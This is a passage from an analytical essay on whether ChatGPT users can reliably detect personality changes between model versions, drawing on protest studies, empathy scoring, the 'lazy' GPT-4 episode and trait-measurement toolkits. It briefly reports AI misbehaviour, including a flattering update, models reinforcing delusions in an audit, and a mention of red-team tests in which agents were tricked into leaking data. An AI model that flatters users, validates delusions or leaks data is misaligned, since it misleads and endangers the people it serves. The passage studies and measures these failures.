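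The test also needs several kinds of pair, mixed at random so that participants don't know which they are seeing:

| Pair | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Natural answers from both models | How well people recognise GPT-4o as they knew it |
| Answers of similar length | Whether they depend on length |
| Answers without emojis, bold text or lists | Whether they depend on formatting |
| Two answers from the same model | How often they report a difference that isn't there |

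For the last kind to work, participants should first say whether the two answers came from the same model or from different ones. If they say "different" for 70% of pairs from different models and 68% of pairs from the same model, they are mostly reacting to ordinary variation between answers. Without this control, a participant's confident explanation of how they recognized the model could be mistaken for evidence that they can tell the models apart.

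If accuracy fell on the plain or equal-length pairs, that would show that people had recognised the models at least partly by their formatting or length, which is still real recognition. Measuring the fall takes more data than measuring recognition itself. Detecting a drop from 60% to 50% when formatting is removed, with the same power, would take about 388 independent trials with formatting and 388 without. The researchers could also test a crude rule such as "pick the one with more emojis". If participants did no better than the rule, they might not be noticing anything subtler.

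A large number of reports could be reliable together even if each person is only modestly accurate. If each person is right 60% of the time and they judge independently, the majority of 100 people will be right about 97% of the time. But people on Reddit read each other's posts before judging, so 4,000 comments may contain far fewer than 4,000 independent observations.

Participants in this test would also know that there might be a difference and would have both answers in front of them. ChatGPT's users had neither advantage in April, when OpenAI changed the model under the same name. To measure whether people notice an unannounced change, OpenAI could ask volunteers to agree to a possible model switch in the next month, then switch the model for a random half. Every few days, all of them would say whether they thought it had happened. Answers from the half whose model stayed the same would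 show how often people sense a change when there has been none.

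## Users' accounts of what was lost, set against scored conversations

Without a blinded identification test, users' posts from the time are the best record of what they thought had changed. Many used the hashtag #keep4o on X, first when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 and again when it retired the model in February 2026. They called the newer models cold or soulless, and some said these models lacked GPT-4o's empathy. Three researchers have classified the protest posts, and two others have tested the empathy claim by scoring the models' answers.

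### Three samples of the protest

*The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared Japanese and English posts from the first two days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined English posts from the first nine days. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) used posts in 38 languages, collected over eight months.

| | Naito | Lai | Wu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 8–9 August 2025 | 6–14 August 2025 | August 2025 to March 2026 |
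| Posts | 74 Japanese, 76 English | 1,482 | 61,846, of which 57,419 were clear enough to classify |
| Accounts | Not reported | 381 | 6,270 |
| Source | Keyword searches, over 90% from X | #keep4o on X, replies included | #keep4o on X, replies excluded |
| Who classified them | The author and GPT-5 | Two people | GPT-4o mini, with a second pass for difficult categories |
| Posts expressing attachment | 78% of Japanese, 38% of English | 27% | 15% |

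The shares in the last row differ so much partly because the researchers counted different things. Wu counted attachment only when a post used it as a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing a change to it, so a tearful farewell with no argument didn't count. Naito put ambiguous posts in whichever category had the stronger emotional tone, which favoured attachment. That rule may also have widened the gap between the languages, because Japanese posts were more often ambiguous. It probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since the two coders disagreed on only 27 posts, and many of those disagreements were about sarcasm and memes, which were more common in English.

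The coders disagreed on 27 of 150 posts, which is a raw agreement of 82%, or about 0.70 after correcting for chance. Naito reports the corrected figure as 0.82, but 0.70 is still respectable. Naito's explanation of the gap, that Japanese culture encourages people to define themselves through relationships, is much less secure because the sample can't separate the effect of culture from differences in who happened to post in each language that weekend.

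Lai's figures are also inconsistent. She reports that 27% of posts have at least one code for relational attachment, but one code in that group, for treating the chatbot as more than a tool, appears on 33% of posts. Either the 27% is too low or Lai grouped the codes differently from her published list.

All three studies also count posts rather than people. Ten accounts wrote 28% of Lai's sample, and one of them posted 79 times. Wu's accounts averaged almost ten posts each. A hashtag that means "keep 4o" also selects people who already want to keep it, so neither Lai nor Wu can estimate how many ChatGPT users missed the model or how many preferred GPT-5 and said nothing.

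### What the protesters said they had lost

The posts are better evidence of what the protesters cared about. Wu assigned each post one main theme. The most common, at 15.3%, was OpenAI's response to the protest and whether users could trust the company. Another 14.9% were about experiences with GPT-4o, 10.9% about organising the campaign, 9.7% about users' rights and the governance of AI, and 9.5% about what made GPT-4o distinctive. Only 2.3% mainly discussed alternatives to it, and 22.8% fitted none of the eight themes.

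Wu also looked for explicit reasons, allowing up to two per post, and found them in 22,879 posts. Of these, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% the model's style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. A quarter appealed to wider social values, and 11% to personalised help or a shared history of working together.

Wu groups empathy with naturalness and a grasp of context under style and quality of answers. That category covers 7,002 posts, or 12% of those Wu could classify, so at most about one in eight of these posts gave a loss of empathy, in this sense, as a reason for keeping GPT-4o. The figure is approximate because Wu's checks on the coding are unfinished. In a sample of 200 posts, a human coder agreed only moderately with the majority of five AI models about this category (0.58 after correcting for chance), and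 Wu has not yet run the same checks on the themes.

In Lai's examples, users meant different things by the same complaint. One user relied on GPT-4o as a creative partner in a business and called its removal without notice a huge blow. Another had named the chatbot Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." A third didn't care whether the new model was smarter, because "a lot of smart people are assholes."

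The loss of choice seems to have been a separate grievance from the loss of a companion. Of the posts that mentioned losing choice, 28% used the language of rights, compared with 15% of other posts. The share was 52% among the 31 posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed". Language about grief and friendship did not rise significantly in either comparison. The pattern matters more than the exact percentages, because 31 posts is a small sample and Lai found the posts with word lists that missed most of the cases her human coders had identified.

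The later posts are also harder to attribute to a particular model. In September 2025, Nick Turley confirmed that ChatGPT might switch from the user's chosen model to another in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation. Someone who complained that autumn that GPT-4o had suddenly gone cold might therefore have been describing a colder reply from another model. Wu classed 7.9% of posts as mainly about such interventions, including new safety mechanisms.

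### A test of the empathy claim

Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, examined the models' replies rather than users' posts. A clinical psychologist scripted 14 conversations, eight about mental health and six like those people have with an AI companion. The invented users included a lonely retiree becoming dependent on the chatbot and a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm. Each script had ten user messages, which stayed the same whatever the model replied. The researchers ran every script five times with each of three OpenAI models, producing 210 conversations and 2,100 replies.

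An AI judge scored each answer from 1 to 10 on six scales, in light of the conversation so far. Empathy meant picking up on the user's feelings, reflecting them back and validating them. Crisis detection meant recognising signs of danger and responding suitably. Advice safety meant avoiding harmful advice and leaving matters that need professional expertise to those qualified.

| Scale | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | *p* |
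|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | 0.115 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | 0.001 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | under 0.001 |

The *p* value is the probability of differences at least this large if the models were really alike. By the usual standard of 0.05, the models differed in crisis detection and advice safety but not in empathy. In the mental health scripts alone, empathy did differ significantly (*p* = 0.023), but GPT-4o scored lower (8.80) than the two newer models (8.92 and 8.91), contrary to what the protesters claimed.

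The largest contrast came early in the conversation with the 17-year-old. GPT-4o averaged 3.6 for crisis detection in the second and third answers, while GPT-5-mini stayed at or above 7.8 throughout. In a conversation about panic attacks, however, GPT-5-mini scored 7.64 for advice safety and GPT-4o scored 9.68.

Keeman and Keeman conclude that users felt a real change but mislabelled it. They say GPT-4o was cautious about advice but often missed crises, while the newer model detects danger but sometimes says too much. Their conclusion is more credible because they had expected GPT-4o to score higher for empathy and reported that it did not.

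### Did users misname the change?

This reading assumes that the models in the study resembled the ones users were comparing, and they may not have. Keeman and Keeman tested a fixed version of GPT-4o from August 2024, several updates older than the one people lost a year later. The study may therefore have measured GPT-4o before it gained much of the warmth that people later missed.

GPT-5-mini was also not the model that replaced GPT-4o in most conversations. Keeman and Keeman call it the default for free users, but at GPT-5's launch ChatGPT switched users to mini models when they reached a usage limit. Comparing the late GPT-4o with gpt-5-chat would have been much closer to what the protesters experienced. Outsiders can no longer make that comparison because, as Wu notes, OpenAI never released a fixed, dated version of the later GPT-4o and ended developers' access to it in February 2026.

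Keeman and Keeman wanted to measure the models' default behaviour, but their system prompt described a supportive assistant and included the instruction to "be warm". If GPT-4o was warm without being asked and GPT-5 was warm only on request, this instruction would hide the difference that users complained about.

The number of conversations is not the main weakness. From the published averages and spreads, GPT-5-mini's lead of 0.10 for empathy has a standard error of

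√[(0.73² + 0.63²) / 70] ≈ 0.115

so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.13 to 0.33. If we treat the conversations as independent, GPT-4o is unlikely to have had an advantage of more than 0.13 points on this scale, with these scripts. That is a fairly convincing absence of a difference.

It's much less clear that the scale would have captured the difference people cared about. All three models had a median score of 9 out of 10, which leaves little room for one to do better. Suppose a user writes that her dog has died. One model offers its condolences, says that losing a companion of 12 years hurts, and asks what he was like. The other does the same but also makes her laugh by being playful and tender about the dog's habits. A judge looking for validation and reflected feelings could reasonably give both a 9, even though the user might miss the second model terribly.

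The judge was EmpathyC, a product of the company Michael Keeman founded. The researchers disclosed this and published their scripts, but they had not yet compared the product's scores with human experts' scores. They also cited research in which superficial features, particularly apologetic wording, could reverse an AI judge's preferences about safety. Such a judge might give a high score to a sentence like "I'm so sorry you're going through this" even if the rest of the answer showed no understanding.

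Tests with scripted users also leave out a shared history with the model, which protesters valued. In Wu's sample, trust and relational continuity was the most common kind of reason for keeping GPT-4o. The invented retiree had never spoken to the model before and couldn't be disappointed when it forgot a private joke. A person who says the new model lacks empathy may mean that it no longer seems to know her, which ten fixed messages from a first-time user can't test.

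Keeman and Keeman offer two explanations for why users felt a loss that doesn't appear in the scores. One is that GPT-4o's quality varied more, so it occasionally showed a striking sensitivity that people remembered, while GPT-5-mini was reliably good but never surprising. But o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more than GPT-4o's (a standard deviation of 0.81, compared with 0.73), and it inspired no comparable movement. The researchers reply that few people used o4-mini for conversation. That may be true, but they didn't ask any users what they remembered, so the explanation remains untested.

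They also suggest that GPT-4o's refusal to give risky advice felt like care. But just over half of the fall in advice safety came from two of the 14 scripts, one about panic attacks and one in which a manipulative user pressed for unsafe medical advice. Someone who used ChatGPT to write fiction or talk about her day would seldom have encountered that change.

A simpler explanation, that people noticed a cooler manner and called it a loss of empathy, fits the evidence at least as well. OpenAI had deliberately made GPT-5 less effusive, and Surge's blinded evaluators more often found its answers robotic. Calling this a loss of empathy is an ordinary use of the word, even if a clinician would choose another. Users may have been wrong about what changed in some cases, but Keeman and Keeman have not shown that they were generally wrong.

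Researchers could still test this with conversations that people saved. They could ask former regular users for old exchanges with GPT-4o, send gpt-5-chat the same messages with the same preceding conversation, and have those users rate the two unlabelled answers for warmth, understanding and usefulness. Independent clinicians could score the same answers for empathy. If the users consistently rated GPT-4o's answers as more understanding while the clinicians saw no difference, the dispute would be mostly about what "empathy" means. The researchers should draw from complete histories, because people keep the conversations they liked, and those would probably favour GPT-4o.

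### The "lazy" GPT-4 of 2023

In August 2025, users knew that the model had changed. Users also complain about changes when the company says it has made none. This happened in late 2023, when many ChatGPT users said that GPT-4 had become lazy and was giving incomplete answers, especially to requests for code.

On 8 December, OpenAI (2023) replied on X that it had heard the feedback, had not updated the model since 11 November, and that "this certainly isn't intentional". One user asked how a model could behave differently if nobody had changed it, and another wondered whether people's expectations were rising.

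OpenAI then clarified that it did not think the model had changed itself. It wrote in a post reproduced by Search Engine Roundtable that only some prompts might be affected, and that "it may take a long time for customers and employees to notice". The company also explained that separate training runs could produce models with quite different personalities and writing styles, even from the same data, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4*. It said that it tested new models with offline evaluations and A/B tests, the same kinds of check that later missed HH's flattery.

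The dates make it doubtful that this episode was a false alarm. OpenAI had released the first preview of GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, as CIO Dive noted, so users had recently received a new model. It appeared to solve fewer problems than its predecessor on some coding benchmarks. In January 2024, OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* announced a version intended to reduce "laziness", in which the model did not complete a task. In February, chief executive Sam Altman said the problem had eased (Nagpaul, 2024, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*).

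Whether the users were right therefore depends on what they were claiming. OpenAI's statement contradicts those who meant that GPT-4 had changed in early December. But those who meant that the model they had by then was less thorough than the one they'd had in October may well have noticed a real change a few weeks late. Most complaints don't include a date, so it is easy to count them as either right or wrong afterwards.

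A similar dispute arose in mid-2023, when users said GPT-4 was getting worse. OpenAI's Peter Welinder denied that the company had made it "dumber" and suggested that people notice more faults as they use a model more heavily, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI: "No, we haven't made GPT-4 dumber"*. The comparison by Chen, Zaharia and Zou soon confirmed large changes between the March and June versions. But according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou thought "getting dumber" was probably an oversimplification because the newer version had also improved slightly on at least one task. Users had detected a change, but Welinder could still have been right that some of them noticed more faults because they were using the model more.

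### Hits and false alarms

The hit rate is the share of real changes to the model that users report, and the false-alarm rate is the share of unchanged periods in which they report a change anyway. A forum where somebody says every week that ChatGPT has got worse will have a hit rate of 100%, but its false-alarm rate will also be 100%, so the company can't use those reports to tell when the model changed.

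As an invented example, suppose that a company changes its model's personality in 10 weeks out of 100, and that users protest in 9 of those 10. If they also protest in 9 of the 90 quiet weeks, a protest has an even chance of being right. If they protest in 45 of the quiet weeks, only 9 protests in 54 are right, or 17%, though the hit rate is still 90%. In general:

odds of a real change after a protest = odds before × (hit rate / false-alarm rate)

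The odds before any protest are 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. A hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10% multiply them by nine, which makes them even. With a false-alarm rate of 50%, the same hit rate multiplies them by only 1.8.

Nobody has published a figure for how often ChatGPT's users report a change when the model hasn't changed. The closest evidence is *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), which analysed 1.26 million blinded votes on Chatbot Arena from May 2023 to August 2024. It included only votes between models whose versions were fixed. Voters could choose either answer, call a tie or declare both answers bad.

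The share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair of unchanged models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month; the overall average was 17.1%. Across 14 pairs that voters saw often in both 2023 and 2024, the share went from 15.5% to 23.3%, and it rose in every pair. Individual voters became harsher over time, and people who joined later were harsher from their first vote. The trend remained after controlling for the language, type and difficulty of the prompts. Chen and colleagues conclude that better models had raised people's standards, so a model that stayed the same would seem to be getting worse.

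These voters were judging answers, not claiming that a model had changed, so the figures don't measure how often users raise false alarms. They do show how false alarms could arise, and they cover the period when users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy. Rising standards explain the 2025 protests much less well. A drift of under two points a month can't cause an outcry in a weekend, and higher standards should have made people more critical of GPT-4o, not desperate to have it back. Voters' preferences between the same two models also showed no trend in 2024, which makes a direct comparison with an old version more trustworthy than a memory of how good it was.

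Expectations can create apparent differences more quickly. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, gave 162 people one of six models for three creative tasks, but often told them it was a better or worse one. Before using the model, participants rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 if they expected a better one than they had, and at 4.79 if they expected a worse one. The gap narrowed after the tasks but did not close, even though the description had no effect on the quality of the work. A new name could therefore change people's opinion of a model by itself. This casts more doubt on the complaints of August 2025 than on those of April, when the name stayed the same.

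Some users also expect a decline before it happens. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about new AI models, describes complaints that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had deteriorated. Anthropic acknowledged a bug that affected the model from 28 to 31 August, so at least some of the complaints were correct. But when the model came out, one user advised others to save their conversations "so you have proof when they quietly make it worse in a few weeks". Someone that suspicious would probably have found a decline even without the bug. Others insisted that the problem continued after Anthropic marked it as resolved, and outsiders can't easily tell whether they were right.

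The well-known cases are a biased sample that makes users look like good detectors. Journalists and researchers return to complaints when a company later admits a fault, while complaints that lead nowhere are soon forgotten. Outsiders can't count false alarms properly because they don't have a list of periods in which nothing changed. OpenAI often adjusted GPT-5 without public documentation, so Naito limited the study of the model to 48 hours. OpenAI could compare its records of changes with the complaints it received each week.

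A company could also decide which complaints to count. Suppose the company in the invented example reacts only when several unrelated users report the same trait and supply prompts that reproduce it. It might then catch 6 of the 10 real changes and raise 2 false alarms in the 90 quiet weeks. Three in four alarms would be correct, but the company would miss four changes instead of one. The April complaints would have passed this test easily, while "GPT-4 feels lazier" would have needed more evidence.

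## Measuring personality differences between versions with software

Users complain only after a new version is released, but software can compare two versions before then, as long as both still answer prompts or someone has saved their answers. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) introduced a free toolkit for this in *Feedback Forensics* and have since revised the study to cover newer models. The toolkit measures traits such as length, layout and tone.

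### From picks to a score

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model is friendlier than an old one. Both models answer the same prompts. An AI judge, or annotator, then picks the friendlier answer in each pair. It gets the answers in random order without the models' names, and it can also decide that both or neither qualify. The toolkit then compares the picks with the models' identities, using three measures:

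- **Relevance** is the share of pairs in which the annotator picked one answer over the other.
- **Cohen's kappa** is the agreement beyond chance, *κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ). Here *p*ₒ is the share of those picks that went to the new model, and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, which is 0.5 because the order is random.
- **Strength** is *κ* × relevance. It runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that the old model shows the trait more.

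In an invented example with 1,000 pairs, the annotator makes 600 valid picks, 420 of them for the new model. Relevance is 600/1,000, or 0.6, and *p*ₒ is 420/600, or 0.7. Kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4, so strength is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

With chance fixed at 0.5, the formula reduces to counting wins and losses. The new model won 420 picks and lost 180, and (420 − 180) / 1,000 is also 0.24. Strength is therefore the new model's lead, calculated like GPT-4o's five-point lead in Surge's blinded ratings, except that the judge chooses the friendlier answer instead of the better one.

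A strength of 0.24 could also come from a trait that arises in only 240 pairs but that the new model shows more strongly every time. Strength doesn't measure the size of the difference, so a model whose answers are always slightly longer can score as high for length as one whose answers are always five times longer.

The usual way to calculate kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each side picks each position. This fails if the new model's answer is always stored first, because the label "new model" then always falls on the first position. In the example, expected agreement would be 0.7, the same as actual agreement, so kappa would be zero. When Findeis and colleagues tried this version on their data, it gave no usable result for any of 400 combinations of model and trait.

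The same calculation can show what human raters reward if their votes replace the models' identities. In 10,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, structured formatting had a strength of 0.17 and greater length 0.16, while complimenting the user's question had only 0.02. Without weighting by relevance, offensiveness would have ranked first by kappa, although it applied to only 70 of the 10,000 pairs.

The toolkit also works on models that outsiders can no longer use. Findeis and colleagues took saved answers from the experimental Llama 4 model that Meta had entered in Chatbot Arena and compared them with new answers from the public version. The experimental model scored 0.97 for length, 0.95 for enthusiasm and 0.92 for complimenting the user's question. OpenAI could do the same with any saved answers from HH.

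### How much ChatGPT changed

To compare versions over time, Findeis and colleagues sent ten models 500 English prompts that people had written for Chatbot Arena. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each answer with GPT-4o's on 40 traits. For each trait, the researchers found the largest difference in strength between any two versions from the same family, then averaged these differences.

The average was 0.26 for three ChatGPT models: GPT-5-Chat, GPT-5.1-Chat and GPT-5.3-Chat. It was 0.13 both for three Gemini models, from 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro, and for four of Anthropic's Claude models, from 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.7. The researchers left GPT-4o out of ChatGPT's average because it was older than any other model in the comparison. ChatGPT changed the most even though its three releases were closer together than those of either rival.

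These are some of the traits that moved most, with GPT-4o at zero:

| Trait | GPT-5-Chat | GPT-5.1-Chat | GPT-5.3-Chat | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More bold and italics | 0.69 | −0.50 | −0.43 | 1.19 |
| More verbose | 0.23 | −0.85 | −0.58 | 1.08 |
| More structured formatting | 0.42 | −0.63 | −0.47 | 1.05 |
| More concise | −0.17 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| More active engagement with the user | 0.53 | −0.01 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
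| More polite | 0.18 | −0.28 | −0.23 | 0.47 |
| Friendlier tone | 0.26 | −0.18 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| Compliments the user's question | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.00 | 0.30 |

The four largest differences all concern length or layout, and two of them, verbosity and concision, measure nearly the same thing. Without the eight traits that the researchers class as format, the published scores average about 0.17 for ChatGPT, 0.13 for Gemini and 0.10 for Claude. By this measure, much of ChatGPT's instability was a sudden move to short, plain answers.

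Even a family that never changed would average slightly above zero, because the method takes the largest of several noisy differences.

Users protested in August that GPT-5 was curt and cold, but in this test GPT-5-Chat was friendlier, more verbose and more empathetic (0.15) than GPT-4o. This is probably because Findeis and colleagues, like Keeman and Keeman, used an old version of GPT-4o, theirs from November 2024. They may also have tested the warmer GPT-5 that followed the protest. The result therefore doesn't show that the protesters were wrong.

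In the first version of the study, the researchers tested GPT-5's reasoning model instead of GPT-5-Chat. The reasoning model scored −0.65 for bold and italics and −0.13 for friendliness, compared with 0.69 and 0.26 for GPT-5-Chat.

### How far to trust the annotator

Two of the researchers labelled 101 comparisons for ten of the traits without seeing which model had written which answer. Gemini's choice, combined from several votes, matched one researcher's 91% of the time and the other's 95%, averaged across traits. The two researchers agreed with each other 88% of the time. The score also depends on whether a trait applies, and agreement on that was lower. Gemini matched each researcher 81% of the time, but only about half the time for concision.

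The human check was a small one by people who had built the toolkit, and some of the figures for single traits rest on three or fewer picks. The ten traits included politeness but not friendliness, empathy, compliments or agreement with the user, so the check doesn't cover most of what people complained about in 2025.

An AI annotator might also favour models from its own family. To test for this, Findeis and colleagues repeated the annotation with Claude Haiku 4.5. The two annotators ranked the ten models similarly on most traits, with a median correlation of 0.83, compared with the roughly 0.93 that would be expected from repeated sampling of one annotator. But they could disagree badly on single traits. GPT-5.1-Chat scored 0.03 for casual language with Gemini as the annotator and 0.63 with Claude. Gemini 2.5 Pro was rated much politer than GPT-4o with Gemini as the annotator (0.47) but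 less polite with Claude (−0.22).

Own-family bias explains only part of this, since neither annotator is from the same family as GPT-5.1-Chat. The annotators may apply different standards for what counts as casual. Their scores for the three ChatGPT models were close for compliments and for bold and italics.

ChatGPT still changes the most between versions when Claude is the annotator instead of Gemini. The average difference between versions, recalculated from Claude's published scores, is about 0.44 for ChatGPT, 0.21 for the Claude models and 0.14 for the Gemini models. But ChatGPT's average is still about 0.37 without the format traits, so Claude's scores show large changes in tone, while Gemini's show mostly changes in layout. To find out which had happened, a company would need people to read a sample of the answers.

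### Recognising a model without describing it

Software can be very good at telling models apart without describing their manner. The program in *Forty Questions* identified ten out of ten hidden models from their one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell" or "Name a poet". It first builds a profile of every known model by asking each question eight times and counting the answers. It then picks the known model most likely to have given the hidden model's answers.

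Suppose model A said "petrichor" (the smell of rain on dry ground) in six of its eight answers and model B never did. The program adds 0.1 to every count so that it treats an answer it hasn't seen before as unlikely but not impossible. A hidden model that says "petrichor" is then 6.1/0.1, or 61 times, as likely to be A as B. One answer isn't conclusive, but the evidence accumulates quickly with more answers. Given 40 answers from one of 94 models, the program identified the right model 92.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% for guessing.

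The method can detect changes that hardly anyone would mind, such as a chatbot's favourite smell changing from lavender to petrichor, and miss changes that people do mind. When the researcher told 14 models to act as "Ava, a friendly assistant", the program still recognised them 91% of the time, given enough answers. That is useful for finding out which model a company is running, but a new system prompt can change a chatbot's manner without changing which model the program identifies.

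The program can choose only among models it has already profiled, so it would have matched an unannounced update like HH to the most similar one, probably another GPT-4o. A developer could instead test whether today's answers differ from last month's. *Forty Questions* includes a similar test on 96 copies of open models run by various companies. Of these, 22 gave answers that differed reliably from those of other copies of the same model, though the program still identified 18 of the 22 as the model the company claimed. Some of the differences came from settings, such as whether the model reasoned before answering, and the test alone can't identify the cause of a change.

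### Traits and prompts chosen in advance

Feedback Forensics describes the change only in terms of its 40 traits. If a model began to mention goblins in unrelated answers, a word count would show it, but none of the traits would.

The list was also written partly in response to HH, so although the toolkit might well have flagged HH, it would have done so with the benefit of hindsight. For two items on the list, complimenting the user's question and agreeing with a user who is factually wrong, the researchers cite OpenAI's account of the April failure. For enthusiasm, they cite a web page about GPT-4o's "glazing".

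The choice of prompts matters as much as the choice of traits to measure. All three ChatGPT models scored between −0.01 and 0.00 for agreeing with users who were wrong. Ordinary prompts rarely contain a false claim to agree with, so the models could still differ on this trait. OpenAI's offline evaluations in April had a similar gap in their prompts, which measuring more traits would not have fixed.

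Letting software propose the traits is a partial remedy. The toolkit can use an earlier method, Inverse Constitutional AI, in which a language model compares pairs of answers and generates rules that might explain why one was chosen. Another tool, VibeCheck, looks for differences across batches of pairs. When Findeis and colleagues ran both on 1,000 human-rated comparisons, Inverse Constitutional AI identified level of detail as a possible gap in their list of traits, and VibeCheck identified completeness and technical complexity.

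Discovered traits are hard to track over time because their names and definitions vary between runs. VibeCheck compared three models with GPT-4o in separate runs and produced 21 traits under 19 different names. A developer could use a discovery tool to find a candidate trait, write a fixed definition of it, and then check saved answers from every earlier version against that definition. This would show when the trait first appeared, but only if the prompts had brought it out and the tool had detected it.

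### The API is not ChatGPT

Findeis and colleagues collected all their new answers through an API, which lets other software send prompts to a model. These answers can differ from the ones people see in ChatGPT. In the researchers' own example, GPT-4o was asked what HTTP stands for and answered in plain text through the API, while the version in ChatGPT used bold text and emojis.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared the API with ChatGPT directly in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. They used the API model names that OpenAI provided for testing the models used in ChatGPT, so the answers should have been similar. Another language model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user with conspiracy theories, signs of mania or speculative ideas. It held 14 conversations of 20 turns with each of GPT-4o and GPT-5 through the API, and another 14 with each in ChatGPT, where research assistants pasted in the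 messages by hand.

Two assistants graded every reply for four harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four protective ones, such as suggesting outside help. They gave each instance one to three points. The table shows the average points per reply.

| | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, ChatGPT | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
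| Sycophancy alone | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| All protective behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Suggesting outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

The audit clearly supports a difference between the interfaces for GPT-4o. Its harmful score was 5.3 points higher through the API, and the published standard errors give a 95% interval of roughly 1.4 to 9.2 if we treat the conversations as independent. GPT-5's score was only 0.3 points lower through the API, with an interval of about −1.8 to 1.2. Kirgis and colleagues call the differences between the interfaces dramatic, which fits GPT-4o much better than GPT-5.

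A researcher using only the API would have correctly found GPT-5 less harmful in these conversations, but would have put the gap at 10.8 points instead of 5.1. Sycophancy alone differed much less between the two routes. However, the assistants agreed poorly when grading it (the correlation for single replies was only 0.21), so the study is a weak test of that trait.

ChatGPT can differ from the API in its system prompt, safety filters, tools and further training. It may also pass a sensitive conversation to another model. OpenAI confirmed this shortly before Kirgis and colleagues ran their API tests in early October. If they tested ChatGPT at about the same time, some replies they attributed to GPT-4o may have come from a different model. That could help explain why "GPT-4o" suggested outside help about 40 times as much in ChatGPT as through the API.

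Results also depend on when a model is tested. In an earlier benchmark, run in mid-August, GPT-5 received the same 14 opening messages under the same API name, and its harmful behaviour outweighed protective behaviour by about ten to one. By October, protective behaviour was far more common. GPT-4o's scores hardly changed between the two tests, so a difference in procedure is unlikely to explain the shift. OpenAI had probably changed the model or something around it while keeping the name.

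Researchers could avoid much of this problem by collecting answers from ChatGPT itself and recording the date. The trait comparison needs only saved answers, not access to the models. Kirgis and colleagues' assistants copied 560 replies from ChatGPT by hand, slightly more than the 500 per model that Findeis and colleagues used.

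## What OpenAI changed in its tests, release rules and product

On 2 May 2025, in its longer account of the April failure, OpenAI promised to change how it approved new versions of ChatGPT. It said it would treat a model's personality as a possible reason to block a launch, sometimes offer an early "alpha" version to volunteers, give hands-on testing more weight, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and write fuller release notes. It also promised better tests of whether its models follow the Model Spec. Nineteen months later, outsiders can check some of these promises against published scores and announcements, but they can see much less of the launch reviews, where OpenAI made its mistake in April.

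### Volunteers, expert testers and release notes

OpenAI planned to introduce the alpha phase only "in some cases". Such a phase might have helped with HH, because volunteers can explain what annoys them, while most people in an A/B test only click. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers an update made that October, does not mention one. The topics listed in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the models that ChatGPT adopted in August 2026, do not include one either. Both documents deal with safety, so OpenAI could have run an alpha test without mentioning it there.

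OpenAI doesn't list hands-on testing of tone among their topics either. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does describe another kind of hands-on testing, in which people inside and outside the company tried to trick "dots", OpenAI's always-on agents, into leaking data or adding outsiders to internal meetings. OpenAI then changed its rules on when an agent must ask for confirmation and retested some of the scenarios. A similar account of the vibe checks would let outsiders judge whether testers' unease about a model's manner now affects its release.

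OpenAI had promised to announce even subtle updates and to explain their known limitations. On 29 October 2026 it updated GPT-6 Luna, the ChatGPT model for people on the free or Go plan or without an account. Plus and Pro subscribers get Luna only after using up their GPT-6 messages. According to Tom's Guide, OpenAI said in the release notes that the update was meant to make answers more concise and reduce excessively flattering language.

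OpenAI disclosed the update's drawbacks the same day in an addendum to Luna's system card. The new version made more factual errors than the previous one on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). Its score on MentalHealthBench, OpenAI's test of how models handle mental health situations, fell from 51.73 to 48.68. The new score had a standard error of about 0.97, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance if the old score had a similar standard error.

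This was much more candid than the note for HH. But as the AI site Mixed pointed out, OpenAI's release note had no sample conversations or before-and-after figures for flattery. Users could learn what OpenAI had tried to change but not how well it had succeeded.

### Where the sycophancy scores went

OpenAI added a sycophancy evaluation after April and published GPT-5's scores in August 2025, but the measure has been hard to track since then. In the October 2025 addendum, OpenAI reported results for emotional reliance, mental health, factual accuracy and several kinds of forbidden content, but none for sycophancy. The August 2026 card has no section on it. The GPT-6 Astra card opens with a seven-point safety overview that covers cybersecurity, alignment and high-risk conversations, among other things, but not sycophancy. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the highlights of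 the November 2026 card, which don't cover sycophancy either, although highlights are weak evidence of what the whole card contains.

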